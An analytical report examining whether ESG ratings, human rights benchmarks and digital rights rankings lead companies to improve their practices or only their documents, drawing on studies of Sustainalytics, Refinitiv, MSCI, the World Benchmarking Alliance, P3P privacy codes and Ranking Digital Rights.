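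One anonymized company's scores show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Between September and October 2011, Sustainalytics raised the weights of 19 of the company's 64 indicators. The company scored higher on only two of those 19, and on three others that had not gained weight, including one whose weight had halved. All five concerned environmental programs, on subjects such as water use, suppliers and farming. It looks as if an analyst updated the company's environmental file in one sitting, perhaps after the company published a new sustainability report. One company is not enough evidence to decide between the explanations, but an update like that would make weights and scores move together even if nobody was responding to the weights.

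The study has had little public criticism of this kind. It won a best paper award at a sustainable finance conference in 2024, but according to *Jess Cornaggia CV* (2026) it was still a working paper in February 2026. Sustainalytics replaced its rating method in October 2019, just after the sample ends, but kept the feedback step.

### Scores that rise without the company doing anything

Some gains in ESG scores come from neither conduct nor paperwork. Most scores compare a company with others in its industry, so a company can move up because its competitors got worse or because the rater added weaker ones. Choi and colleagues studied the rater Refinitiv's expansion of its US coverage from roughly 1,000 companies to 3,000. The added companies had lower scores, and the scores of companies already covered changed mechanically. Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024) report this result in *Do Firms Care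 About ESG Ratings*, along with an estimate by Benuzzi and colleagues that, on average, less than 45% of the variation in Refinitiv's scores comes from a company's own ESG performance.

Changes in scoring method can have a similar effect. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reviewed 155 upgrades by MSCI, another large ESG rater, and concluded that as many as half of the companies were upgraded only because the formula had changed.

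Raters also have interests of their own. Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM. Both buyers earn fees from the companies whose credit they rate. *Do commercial ties influence ESG ratings* (2024) found that the ESG ratings of their existing paying clients rose by about 17% of a standard deviation after the purchases. In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (2025), Tang, Yan and Yao found higher ratings for companies that shared a major owner with the rater, partly because the owner passed on favorable but unimportant information about them. Information can therefore influence a score without a formal feedback step.

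### Refinitiv stops rewarding silence

In April 2020, Refinitiv changed how it scored items that a company didn't report on, from half of the maximum score to zero. If you ignore the weights and the comparison with other companies, a company that reported on half of the items and scored perfectly on those would have received 75 under the old method and 50 under the new one, without any change in its practice or its documents.

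Kiesel and Schnitzler compared the same companies' scores as downloaded in February and September 2020. Scores fell for 86% of companies. The average drop across the whole sample was 7.8 points, and the largest was 25. The researchers then used data from 2018 to 2023 on 6,149 companies worldwide to see what those with the largest losses did next.

Those companies regained many of the points they had lost. Only 40% of the companies that lost more than ten points had published a sustainability report before the change, but over 80% had one two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60% by 2022. The companies also became more likely to answer S&P Global's surveys, and their S&P Global scores rose too, which makes it less likely that the recovery was a quirk of Refinitiv's formula. But S&P Global also scores disclosure, so a new sustainability report could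 raise both scores.

The change in reporting is much larger than anything in the Sustainalytics data, and it fits Refinitiv's stated reason for changing its method, which was to encourage companies to disclose more. A first sustainability report gives outsiders something to check, but a committee is harder to judge because it might meet every week with the power to stop projects, or once a year to approve the report.

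Kiesel and Schnitzler don't claim that the new method caused these changes. The companies that lost the most were already publishing more before April 2020, and they may have been late starters catching up as sustainability reports became normal. They were also no more likely to join the UN Global Compact, which you would expect them to have done if managers had been collecting every available point.

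Carbon emissions followed a different pattern. The companies whose scores rose under the new method tended to be heavy emitters, presumably because regulators and investors had been asking them for figures for years. These companies then reduced their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) and the emissions of their suppliers and customers. The fall in their total emissions was not statistically significant.

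The companies with the most paperwork emitted the most, and they were also the ones that cut their emissions. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that companies just beginning to report may take longer to cut theirs. If so, better disclosure could precede better practice by several years, as supporters of ratings expect. But the new method had raised the heavy emitters' scores, so a lower grade probably did not push them to cut emissions.

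### After an upgrade or a downgrade

MSCI sorts companies into seven grades from CCC to AAA. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023), in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, followed 3,665 listed US companies through 4,679 changes of grade between 2013 and 2020. Of five major ratings, only MSCI's explained which shares US funds with an ESG mandate held. Two years after a change of grade, these funds owned 13.1% less of a downgraded company than before and 17.1% more of an upgraded one. Share returns after downgrades were as much as 3.78% lower than otherwise expected.

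Companies therefore had a reason to care, although perhaps not a strong one. The ESG funds owned about 0.03% of the average company, so a 17.1% increase in their holdings is about 0.005% of its shares. A chief executive could safely ignore a change that small, but might not ignore the fall in the share price.

MSCI scores a company's exposure to a risk separately from how well it manages that risk, so Berg and colleagues could look at management alone. After a downgrade, companies did not manage environmental or social issues any better. Their governance, which includes matters such as how the board works, improved by a fairly small amount. After an upgrade, governance tended to slip. Berg and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial than environmental or social ones.

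This is evidence that companies changed more than their wording, because changing a board changes who makes decisions. But the measure of practice is still MSCI's own score, which relies partly on what companies disclose. The pattern could also arise without any response from companies. If an analyst mistakenly scores a company too low, the company is downgraded, and its score recovers when the analyst corrects the error. Likewise, a score falls after an undeserved upgrade is corrected.

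Berg, Jess Cornaggia and others argue in a working paper that MSCI, the world's largest ESG rater, sometimes kept grades steady when the underlying data warranted a change, as MIT Sloan (2026) reported in July. MSCI rejects the claim and says the researchers could not accurately reconstruct its scores, in part because they did not account for a change of method in 2020. If the researchers are right, some companies changed their practices well before their grades moved, and a study that measures conduct only from the date of a grade change would miss this.

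Bad press may change companies' conduct more than ratings do. Berg and colleagues compare their results with a study by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found that companies improved their environmental and social practices after bad press, with large effects on environmental practices. The two studies used different countries, methods and data, so the contrast may not mean much. Still, the company and everyone else can learn exactly what went wrong from a news story about a chemical leak, but not from a downgrade from BBB to BB.

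Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied how companies responded to being rated for the first time. According to Kiesel and Schnitzler's summary, companies with poor initial ratings improved their ESG performance more than those with good ones. Embarrassment could explain this, but so could the cheaper improvements usually available to poor performers. The result suggests that a rating can do some good in the companies that need it most.

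A good rating may lead a company to perform worse. The companies in Tang, Yan and Yao's study whose ratings were elevated at the start performed worse later. Their ratings may have been too generous to begin with, so the later results could reflect what the companies were like all along. But governance also slipped after MSCI upgrades, and together the two findings give reason to doubt that praise will keep companies improving.

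### What managers say and what companies write

Researchers have also asked managers directly. For *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings*, Clementino and Perkins interviewed people at 18 Italian companies. According to Kiesel and Schnitzler's summary, they concluded that companies mainly improved their disclosure and did less about their performance. Slager and Gond (2022) covered 60 companies in several countries and found managers ambivalent. Under pressure from investors and others whose opinions they valued, many took symbolic steps to raise a rating without changing much in practice.

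Not every company tries to raise its ratings. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence*, a study of 13 listed German companies published in *Business Strategy and the Environment* in May 2026, sorts them into four types, including "Passive Receivers" and "Selective Engagers". A company with several conflicting ratings may reasonably decide that some of them aren't worth the trouble. Differences like these could help explain why the average effect in the Sustainalytics data is so small, since a few energetic companies would be averaged with many that paid no attention.

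Managers have reasons to describe their motives favorably, so those who admit they mostly worked on the reporting are probably telling the truth. Interviews are less useful for estimating how common this is, because people who agree to talk to researchers about ESG ratings are likely to work at companies that take the ratings seriously, and 18 or even 60 companies can't represent the thousands that raters cover.

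Scores and interviews both leave out the wording of the documents. The best comparison for wording comes from financial reporting. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang (2023) studied the reports that US companies file with the securities regulator, which investors increasingly read with software. Companies whose reports had more automated readers made them easier for software to process. After two researchers published a list of words that sound negative in financial writing in 2011, these companies used fewer of those words. The list worked much like a published rubric. Financial reports carry legal risks that most ESG policies do not, so companies may feel freer to reword a policy on water or human rights.

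### Data that would settle the question

The studies agree most about quick gains. When a score rises within a month or two of a change in the rubric, better practice is an unlikely reason. New paperwork, a closer look by the analyst or a change in the formula are all more plausible. Over two or three years, companies publish more and set up committees, and some improve their governance. There is little evidence that ratings lead them to treat workers or the environment better, though Chatterji and Toffel's result leaves that possibility open. None of the later studies follows companies for much more than three years, so they can't rule out the slower improvement that supporters of ratings expect. Scores still carry some information, since Serafeim and Yoon found that the average of several raters' scores predicts later ESG news, although a single rater's score may not.

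Raters already have most of the data researchers need to tell the explanations for higher scores apart. For each indicator, researchers would need the draft score that the company saw, the final score and the company's published documents from both dates. They would also need a measure of practice that matches the indicator, such as injury records for a safety policy or metered water use for a water program.

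| What raised the score | Draft and final scores | Company's published text | Matching measure of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company changed its practice | Draft already higher, if the analyst noticed | May or may not change | Improves |
| The company wrote a new policy after seeing the draft | Final score higher than draft | New or reworded | Unchanged at first |
| The company sent in an old policy | Final score higher than draft | Older policy newly published, or no change | Unchanged |
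| The analyst searched harder | Draft already higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Comparing scores before and after a change of weight is still unreliable because raters don't choose their changes at random. A rater may give water more weight because droughts are in the news, and companies may be saving water for the same reason. The rater could solve this by raising the weight for a randomly chosen half of its companies a year before the rest. If only the first group's scores rose that year, the weight would be the likely cause, and the documents and meter readings would show whether the companies had saved any water.

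## What human rights benchmarks show about commitments and conduct

Human rights benchmarks publish some of the detail that ESG researchers lack. On forced labor, for example, the World Benchmarking Alliance has recorded separately whether a company sets rules for its suppliers, whether it helps them follow the rules and whether it reports progress. Anyone can look up a company's results and see how much it does beyond making a promise.

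The Alliance's Corporate Human Rights Benchmark relies on company documents, so even its points for practice depend on what companies report doing. In a disclaimer quoted in *Ranking for human rights?*, the Alliance warns that a zero means only that researchers could not find the required information in public sources.

### A promise in 2020 and a zero in 2022

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2022 Insights Report* (2022) concluded that companies had yet to act on their commitments to engage with the people their business affects. In the 2020 round, 66% of companies had made this commitment, but in 2022, 71% scored zero on regular engagement.

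The two samples don't match. The 2020 round covered about 230 companies in five industries. The 2022 round covered 127 in food, electronics and car manufacturing, and left out clothing and extractives (oil, gas and mining). In its 2021 revision, the Alliance had also dropped the indicator for the promise, so none of the 127 has a 2022 score for it.

The two figures describe different sets of companies, so they give only a wide range for how many companies made the promise and then scored zero. If the sets were the same, the share would be at least 37%. Suppose instead that the 66% refers to all 230 companies and that these include the 127 in the 2022 sample. Then about 152 companies had made the promise, and at most 103 of them were outside the 2022 sample, so at least 49 of the 127 had promised. Since 37 of the 127 scored some points for regular engagement, the number that promised and scored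 zero could be as low as 12 or as high as 90.

A company that scored zero may still have spoken to people, because under the scoring rules of the time it could meet part of an indicator's basic requirements and receive no points.

### The same companies in the same round

Other results avoid this problem by comparing a promise with a harder step taken by the same group of companies in the same year. The 2023 figures come from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2023 Insights Report* (2023), and the latest figures come from the benchmark's results page.

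| Round and companies | Promise, rule or channel | Harder step |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, 57 food companies | 63% forbid suppliers to restrict workers' freedom of movement | 9% work with suppliers on it; 2% report progress |
| 2022, 43 electronics companies | 93% have supplier rules on the fees that workers pay to get a job | 33% help suppliers; 9% monitor and report progress |
| 2023, 110 clothing and extractives companies | 77% commit to respect human rights | 61% take at least one step of due diligence; 27% show that they consult the people affected |
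| 2023, same 110 companies | 91% have a complaints channel for all workers | 10% involve users in how it is designed or improved |
| 2026, about 105 companies in five industries | 87% put human rights in supplier contracts | 39% commit to responsible purchasing |

Responsible purchasing means paying suppliers on time and not pressuring them with low prices or last-minute orders. Such pressure is a common cause of the overtime that the contracts forbid. The 39% that commit to responsible purchasing have not necessarily put it into practice.

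KnowTheChain, a benchmark on forced labor run by the Business and Human Rights Centre, most recently scored 45 food and beverage companies. Commitment and governance was the highest-scoring category in every region. US companies led in that category but fell behind on recruitment and enabling workers' rights. They scored below the global average on purchasing practices and remedy, and averaged 17 out of 100 overall.

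The 2026 percentages make companies in general look better than they are, because the Alliance chose the 105 from those that had ranked in the top 20 of their industries. Of the 2,000 companies it assesses more briefly, fewer than 10% assess human rights risks in their supply chains, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA benchmarks find fewer than 10% of world's most influential companies assess* (2026).

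### Five years of scores

A gap seen in one year could close later. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) compares each company's first assessment since 2018 with its most recent one, up to 2023, using only the 96 elements that stayed much the same as the rubric changed.

| Area | Requirements met in latest assessment | Change since first, in percentage points |
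|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 |
| Board accountability | 21% | +7 |
| Management systems | 30% | +7 |
| Due diligence | about 25% | +4 |
| Remedies and complaints | 28% | +6 |
| Company practices | 15% | +4 |

Companies gained slightly more on boards and management systems than in the first row, which suggests they weren't mainly adding approved sentences to their policies. But many of those gains could also be made through paperwork. The share of companies with human rights terms in their contracts rose by 22 points to 61%, and the share that had put a senior manager in charge of human rights rose by the same amount to 59%.

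Progress was slowest where a company would have to spend money or change how it buys. On average, companies met 12% of the requirements for responsible purchasing, one point more than at the start. The share of companies acting on their main human rights risks in the supply chain stayed at 16%. Living wages are an exception that skeptics have to explain. The share of companies paying one rose by 7 points, though only to 10%, and that figure relies on what the companies report.

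The Alliance also found that companies that improved their management systems tended to improve in other areas, and that progress on management systems accounts for 47% of the variation in progress elsewhere. It recommends that companies start with management systems. That may be good advice, but the same correlation would appear if companies gained points in several areas at once by publishing their first thorough human rights reports.

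### Writing for points, slow progress or silence

On supply chains, the gap between commitments and conduct widened between 2018 and 2023. The share of requirements that companies met rose 9 percentage points on contracts but only 1 point on purchasing, and 163 of the 181 companies assessed on purchasing made no progress or went backwards. The gap may exist because practice takes longer to change than policy, but if so, it should narrow with time. A clothing company, for example, can approve a policy in a month and then need years to change how its buyers place orders.

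The Alliance points to 30 top performers that closed the gap, meeting 72% of the purchasing requirements after a rise of 35 points. Their results show that companies can do this in five years. But 30 companies at 72% are enough to produce the 12% average across all 181, so the others must have scored close to zero. Most companies have therefore made almost no progress so far. Car makers had only two years between their assessments, which is hardly long enough to judge their progress.

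The retailer Next, which complained in 2017 that the benchmark missed much of its work on supply chains, offered the kinder explanation that companies do more than they report. This is most plausible for companies that ignore the Alliance. In 2022, 46 of the 127 companies scored zero on due diligence, and 31 of them had not engaged with the assessment. The scores don't show what those 31 were doing.

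The other 15, among them Nvidia, Panasonic and Kroger, had engaged with the researchers and still scored zero. A company with a working process could have pointed the researchers to a description of it. In the 2023 round, the World Benchmarking Alliance also accepted documents that companies published after seeing their draft scores, up to deadlines in June and July. A company may have legal reasons not to disclose a process, but a zero that remains after this stage is better evidence that the process is missing than a zero nobody contested.

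Those deadlines also gave companies a chance to write documents to earn points, and about half of the companies in the 2023 round engaged. The Alliance has not said how many of the gains came from documents published during the feedback stage.

At least one company, the chocolate maker Hershey, has said that ratings influenced its policies. It told the World Benchmarking Alliance that it had looked at its "strategic gaps (including those identified by raters and rankers)" and refined several policies and standards as a result. It updated its human rights policy in 2023. But the Alliance had already named Hershey in 2022 as one of two companies that stood out for involving affected people in due diligence. As far as public evidence shows, a company can revise its documents with a rubric in mind and still do more than most of its competitors.

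The 2026 leaders don't seem to have pursued every easy point either. Eni, the Italian oil company, came first with 94.4 out of 100 but scored 50 on policy commitments. Puma came second with 92.7 and scored 33.3 on policy. Policy commitments were worth 8% of the total, so Puma missed about 5 points that a few sentences would have earned. Perhaps its lawyers objected to those sentences, which would suggest that companies take at least some of this wording seriously.

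Engagement is just as hard to interpret. All of the top 30 food companies in 2022 had engaged with the World Benchmarking Alliance, and nine of the bottom ten had not. Talking to the raters may help a company improve its practice or teach it which documents to publish. The companies that care most may also be the ones that reply.

The benchmark's supporters expect investors to use the scores to push companies, but the results have been modest. In May 2021, 208 investors managing $5.8 trillion wrote to 58 companies that had scored zero on due diligence. By the 2022 round, 12 had improved. Laws may have done more. In countries that require companies to carry out human rights due diligence, the share acting on supply chain risks rose by 11 points to 29%. In other countries it fell to 14%. Both groups faced the same rubric and public ranking, so the ranking alone evidently wasn't enough to make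 the second group improve. Countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways, and the laws may also lead companies to report more, so the 11-point rise may overstate the gains for workers.

### Rio Tinto after Juukan Gorge

In 2020, Rajiv Maher warned that when a ranking consists mostly of "inputs", meaning what a company says about its policies and procedures, investors who rely on it may unknowingly fund practices that harm people. Magdalena Bexell takes up this criticism in *Ranking for human rights?* and adds that a rater's choice of sources determines which human rights problems it can detect. She also says that companies and investors learn what responsibility means from the benchmark, which gives procedures about as much weight as results.

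The strongest examples for the criticism come from mining, including Vale's dam collapse and Rio Tinto's destruction of the caves at Juukan Gorge. The site was 46,000 years old and sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. The benchmark attached a statement to Rio Tinto's 2019 result, saying it would be "inappropriate" to keep ranking the company first in mining without mentioning the destruction. Rio Tinto said it was very sorry for the distress it had caused and announced a board review of how it managed heritage sites.

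Rio Tinto ranked second among 57 extractives companies in the 2020 results. Because of the pandemic, the benchmark scored most industries that year only on commitments, due diligence and access to remedy. In 2023 Rio Tinto came fifth of 55 with 43.9 points, after the Alliance capped its score under a special process for companies involved in catastrophic events. In 2026 it came third in the whole benchmark with 90.0 points, including full marks for remedies and grievance mechanisms.

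Rio Tinto may well have improved in nearly six years, but the scores are not enough to confirm it, because the Alliance changed the rubric so much between 2023 and 2026 that the score of Repsol, a Spanish oil company, also rose, from 65.9 to 89.4. Rio Tinto earned full marks for remedies by describing its complaints channels, procedures and approach to putting harm right. No element in that area covers whether the people harmed thought the remedy was adequate.

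The Alliance assessed 174 serious allegations made by outsiders in 2022 and found that high scorers faced allegations too, and that low scorers did not attract more. Unilever had the highest score of any food company and four allegations against it. Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese liquor company at the bottom of the list, had none. The Alliance suggests two possible explanations. Journalists and campaigners may watch famous companies more closely, or companies may set up better processes after they get into trouble. Either could hide a real difference in conduct, so the number of allegations neither confirms the scores nor shows that they are worthless.

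The companies' responses are more revealing because outsiders identified the cases. Companies earned points for a public reply in 72% of cases. In 5% they had engaged with the people affected to understand the causes, and in 5% they had either provided a remedy that satisfied the victims or taken part in an independent process that cleared the company.

### How the weights changed

The World Benchmarking Alliance reported in 2020 that a main challenge was the disconnect between companies' commitments and processes and their results. In 2021 it consulted about 160 people and organizations from 43 countries about revising the rubric. The revision gave company practices more weight and removed a separate theme on transparency. Another revision followed in October 2024. In *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025), the Alliance announced that the next round would use only part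 of the methodology.

| Area | 2021 revision | October 2024 methodology | Weights used for the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 10%, with board accountability | 5% | 8% |
| Board accountability | (included above) | 5% | 8% |
| Management systems | 25%, with due diligence | 15% | 25% |
| Due diligence | (included above) | 15% | 25% |
| Remedies and complaints | 20% | 20% | 34% |
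| Company practices | 25% | 20% | Not scored |
| Response to serious allegations | 20% | 20% | Not scored |

The weight given to practices fell from 25% to 20% in 2024, mostly because the World Benchmarking Alliance moved three indicators, including the one on purchasing, from practices to management systems and adjusted the weights to match. The change for the 2026 results was substantive, with performance falling from 40% of the score to zero by Bexell's grouping.

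The 5% weight for policy commitments, which looks like a sensible response to critics, has therefore never been used in a published ranking. One sentence committing the company to respect human rights is worth about 0.28 points under the full methodology. It was worth 2 points in the 2026 results because fewer indicators shared a larger weight. About 40 of the 65 remaining elements are scored on whether the company "describes" something. One indicator, worth 8.5 points, covers remedies for harm. A company that has identified no harm can earn most of those points by describing what it would do, as many as a company that has compensated people earns for describing what it did.

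The World Benchmarking Alliance made the cut because it wanted to overlap with its larger benchmark of 2,000 companies, meet investors' priorities and concentrate on the indicators it considers most influential, such as purchasing and supply chain mapping. It calls the change "a strategic and temporary adaptation to current operational realities". But this was the second time, after 2020, that it had responded to a difficult year by leaving out practices and allegations for most or all of the companies it scored. Practices are harder to assess than policies, so leaving them out is an obvious way to save effort.

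The indicators on actual working hours were among those left out, so a clothing company would have earned the same two-thirds of a point for publishing a 60-hour limit whether or not it kept to the limit.

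## What privacy rankings and machine-read privacy statements show

Researchers read the human rights policies they score, but in the 2000s Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser judged websites' privacy statements by software alone. A website that failed the test was penalized immediately, and the rules were public, so site owners had both the motive and the means to write for the test.

### How Internet Explorer judged a privacy statement

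A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in, and others let advertisers follow them from site to site. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the one whose site the person is visiting.

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard that let site owners describe their privacy practices in a form software could read. An owner could publish a full privacy policy in a fixed format and could also send a compact policy with a cookie. The compact policy was a short code of tokens, most of them three letters long, each with a set meaning. PHY meant that the site collected details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. TEL meant that it made marketing calls, and TELo meant that people could opt out of them.

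Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, describe what Internet Explorer did with these codes at its default setting, which few people changed:

1. A page loads an advertisement from another company's server, and the server sends a cookie.
2. The browser checks whether a code came with the cookie. If there is no code, it rejects the cookie.
3. If there is a code, the browser looks for combinations of tokens which mean that the company collects identifying information without offering people a choice. It rejects the cookie if it finds one.
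4. It accepts every other cookie.

The weakness is in the third step. Under P3P, leaving out a token meant declaring that the site did not engage in that practice. Internet Explorer ignored tokens it didn't recognize and didn't check that the required ones were present, so a site that sent a single made-up word passed.

### What 33,139 websites sent

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues collected codes from 33,139 sites, including the 100 most visited sites, sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and a large set of addresses from a privacy search engine. They wrote software to look for undefined tokens, missing tokens and contradictions, such as a code meaning that a site makes marketing calls but doesn't collect phone numbers.

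They found at least one of these errors in 11,176 codes, or 34%. Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98% of the faulty codes, and it would have rejected only 381 codes in the whole collection. That pass rate doesn't prove that owners were lying. An owner whose honest code would fail had little reason to send one, since the browser would block the cookie either way.

Many of the errors were probably careless. Owners wrote OPT for OTP, or used a token from an early draft of the standard. One web host, Tripod, accounted for 23% of the faulty codes. An earlier study, *P3P deployment*, had found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies. Internet Explorer did not use full policies to block cookies, so site owners evidently had nothing to gain from those errors.

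Other codes are harder to excuse. Amazon sent only the token AMZN, and its film database IMDb sent IMDB. Facebook's entire code in 2009 was HONK. By 2010 the company had replaced this with two genuine tokens, DSP and LAW, which mean that there are ways to resolve privacy disputes and that a law may determine the remedies. Neither token describes what Facebook did with anyone's data. According to its written policy, Facebook used cookies for advertising and other purposes and stored them for an extended period.

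The most common faulty code, CAO PSA OUR, came from a Microsoft support page. Internet Explorer sometimes treated part of a site's own page as third-party content and blocked its cookies, which could break the site, and Microsoft recommended sending the code to fix this. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times. Many of the owners who copied it probably only wanted their sites to work, but the code describes particular practices, and Microsoft recommended it whether or not a site followed them.

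An article on the O'Reilly technology blog recommended a longer code that "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". The code appeared 4,360 times, and only 12 of the sites using it had the full policy that the standard required. Every token in the code is genuine, and the researchers' software found no errors in it. Among other things, the code declares that the site keeps no information identified with the visitor.

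Leon and colleagues then looked for privacy policies written for human visitors on 30 of these sites. They could find none on 15 sites, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the code. If the same is true of all 4,360 sites, the share of faulty or misleading codes in the collection rises from 34% to 47%.

A question-and-answer site had also printed a sample code, but with a warning that owners must describe their own practices truthfully. Leon and colleagues found no copies of it. The warning may have deterred copying, or perhaps fewer people saw the page.

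### A stricter test would have caught the clumsiest codes

Leon and colleagues expected site owners to correct their codes if Internet Explorer checked for errors, but they also thought harder-to-detect errors might become more common. Microsoft later added a partial check, an option in versions 10 and 11 of the browser that rejects any code with an undefined token (*Strict P3P Validation*, 2013). The option was off by default. The table applies both tests to codes from the 2010 study.

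| Code | Who sent it | What is wrong with it | Default test | Strict option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMZN | Amazon | Made-up token | Passes | Fails |
| DSP LAW | Facebook | Leaves out every statement about data | Passes | Passes |
| CAO PSA OUR | 2,756 sites, from Microsoft's page | Leaves out what the site collects and how long it keeps it | Passes | Passes |
| NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM | 4,360 sites, from the O'Reilly blog | Didn't match the written policy wherever researchers found one to compare | Passes | Passes |

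A browser that also checked for missing tokens would have caught the second and third codes. No check of the code alone could catch the fourth, because an honest site with the practices it declared would have sent the same tokens. Someone would have to compare the code with the site's conduct, or at least with its other documents.

Of the 391 sites that sent codes and were certified by TRUSTe, an outside certifier, 34% had errors in their codes, the same share as in the whole collection. Leon and colleagues concluded that TRUSTe was not reviewing the codes.

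The codes were also supposed to bind the companies that sent them. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a legally binding statement that consumers could rely on. By 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had acted against companies, sometimes in court, over deceptive written policies, but never over a machine-readable one. In 2012, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Accuses Google of Violating Internet Explorer's Privacy Settings*, Microsoft complained that Google was getting its cookies accepted with a code that did not state what Google intended to do with them.

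Some site owners may have added an opt-out so that they could pass honestly, which would have benefited their visitors. It is unclear from the codes how many did this, but thousands of owners used a written workaround instead when one was available and nobody compared statements with practice.

### How Ranking Digital Rights scores disclosure

Ranking Digital Rights has people read the policies, so a meaningless statement such as "HONK" would earn no points. Its researchers ask a series of questions for each indicator and give 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and zero for none. They leave out questions that don't apply to a company and average the rest. A company that fully answers one of four questions, partly answers another and doesn't address the other two scores 37.5 on that indicator.

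The method does not adjust for national law. If a government forbids a company to reveal how many surveillance demands it receives, the company gets the same zero as one that chooses not to reveal the number. This treats users everywhere alike, but readers can't tell from a low score whether the company or its government is responsible.

As in the human rights benchmark, companies see a draft score first. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, this lets them identify policies that "they can easily disclose or improve upon". Rebecca MacKinnon, the founder of Ranking Digital Rights, says the aim of the whole project is to get companies to improve.

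### Better principles in 2020

Ranking Digital Rights' *Key findings* for 2020 has the subtitle "Companies are improving in principle, but failing in practice". Many companies' total scores fell that year because the rubric gained new indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising. The researchers therefore also compared 2019 and 2020 scores using only the questions that had not changed. On those questions, 22 of 24 companies improved, while Google and AT&T declined.

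The improvements were mostly in commitments. Most companies still scored poorly on assessing risks to users' rights, talking regularly with civil society groups and remedying harm. None of the 26 companies disclosed anything about assessing the risks that targeted advertising poses to privacy or free expression.

"Practice" in the subtitle largely means what companies disclose about their procedures. Ranking Digital Rights says that Amazon may well have stronger privacy practices than its policies reflect. Its evidence on how companies enforce content rules does include at least one outside check, by the news site The Markup, which found that Facebook and Google had both run advertisements for merchandise linked to a far-right militia, although both had banned such advertisements.

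The number of companies that conducted any kind of human rights assessment had also grown every year since 2015. Supporters of rankings can fairly cite this as evidence that companies were doing more than making promises, even if most of the assessments covered only government demands.

### What became of the most improved companies

Ranking Digital Rights' *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* lists Mail.Ru, the Russian owner of the social network VK, as one of the two most improved companies. Mail.Ru had published explicit commitments to privacy and freedom of expression and clarified how it handled users' information and government demands for it. But Ranking Digital Rights found that the company disclosed almost nothing about how it handled government demands to remove content, although no law stopped it from describing at least some of the process.

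In March 2021 Russian authorities fined VK for leaving up videos that promoted protests. VK first planned to challenge the rulings in court, but by September it appeared to have changed course, and it blocked the accounts of several former opposition leaders. When Ranking Digital Rights reviewed VK's documents for its next scorecard, which covered policies in force on 1 November 2021, a commitment from 2020 "had disappeared". VK has since stopped disclosing how it handles government requests for users' data, and in 2025 Ranking Digital Rights was still asking it to restore the commitment.

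Mail.Ru did not keep the promise when it was first seriously tested, and the promise earned points in only one ranking. This doesn't show that Mail.Ru wrote it for the ranking, because its managers may have meant it and then found that they could not defy the government. Either way, VK's users gained only a public statement that they could quote for a short time.

The other company, the South African telephone group MTN, published new statements on human rights and more detail about how it responds to outside demands. It also said it might reject private requests for users' data that were inappropriate or too broad. In the same year, MTN shut down networks on government orders in Benin, Guinea, Liberia and Sudan. It had committed to push back against such orders, and in some cases it notified users when it carried them out. MTN had just appointed a new chief executive, which may explain the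 changes better than the ranking does.

MTN also published its first transparency report in November 2020, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, published its first human rights policy the same month. Both documents came two months after the cut-off for the 2020 ranking, so neither counted toward that year's scores. A company writing only for points would have tried to meet the deadline, although either company could have been thinking of the next round.

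Baidu promised to respect privacy unless the law provides otherwise, and its promise on free speech applies only "in accordance with national laws and regulations". In China, these exceptions cover most of the situations in which a user would need the promises. Ranking Digital Rights still valued the policy as a signal to users and investors and as a tool for campaigners.

### Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in 2025

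Five years later, the largest gains in the ranking came from China. Zhang reports in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* that on governance, the category covering commitments and oversight, Alibaba gained 21 points, Tencent nearly 15 and Baidu 11. Ranking Digital Rights had used the same indicators as in 2022 and rechecked a few old scores for consistency, so a change in the scoring formula can't explain the rise.

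Alibaba and Tencent committed to human rights for the first time. All three companies described how their managers and boards oversee such matters. Alibaba also described privacy training for employees and a confidential channel for reporting concerns, but its governance score was still only 29%.

Zhang attributes this to pressure from investors, on top of a long government crackdown on the industry. In 2022 Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent and Baidu because of their role in China's internet censorship. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Tencent Holdings Limited*, over 40 European investors then sold $1.2 billion of Tencent shares, and Tencent responded by adding to its governance disclosures.

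If that account is right, the response did not address the complaint. Tencent's new commitment does not specifically mention users' freedom of expression. All three companies still publish nothing about government demands to restrict content or hand over data. Chinese law prevents companies from disclosing key information about surveillance, so they may have had little choice. Their scores rose on oversight and training because they could make improvements there.

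The companies probably did not raise their scores by writing policies at the last minute. Alibaba and Baidu did give Ranking Digital Rights feedback for the first time, after its *Why Won't Chinese Companies Talk to Us?* had described years of near silence. But the researchers counted only policies in force on 1 August 2024, so a document written later in response to a draft score would not have helped. Tencent, which Zhang does not list among the companies that newly engaged, gained more than Baidu. All three could still have spent the previous three years writing policies to fit the public indicators.

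Descriptions of risk assessments are the hardest to judge. Alibaba said it would "regularly review data privacy risks related to human rights". This could be a new kind of review or an existing privacy check described in a term that raters look for. Baidu said it works with outside human rights experts. Ranking Digital Rights' *Baidu, Inc* credits the company with a regular assessment but notes that it published nothing more about its scope or findings. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) concluded that it "remained unclear" how the three companies' gains translate into practice.

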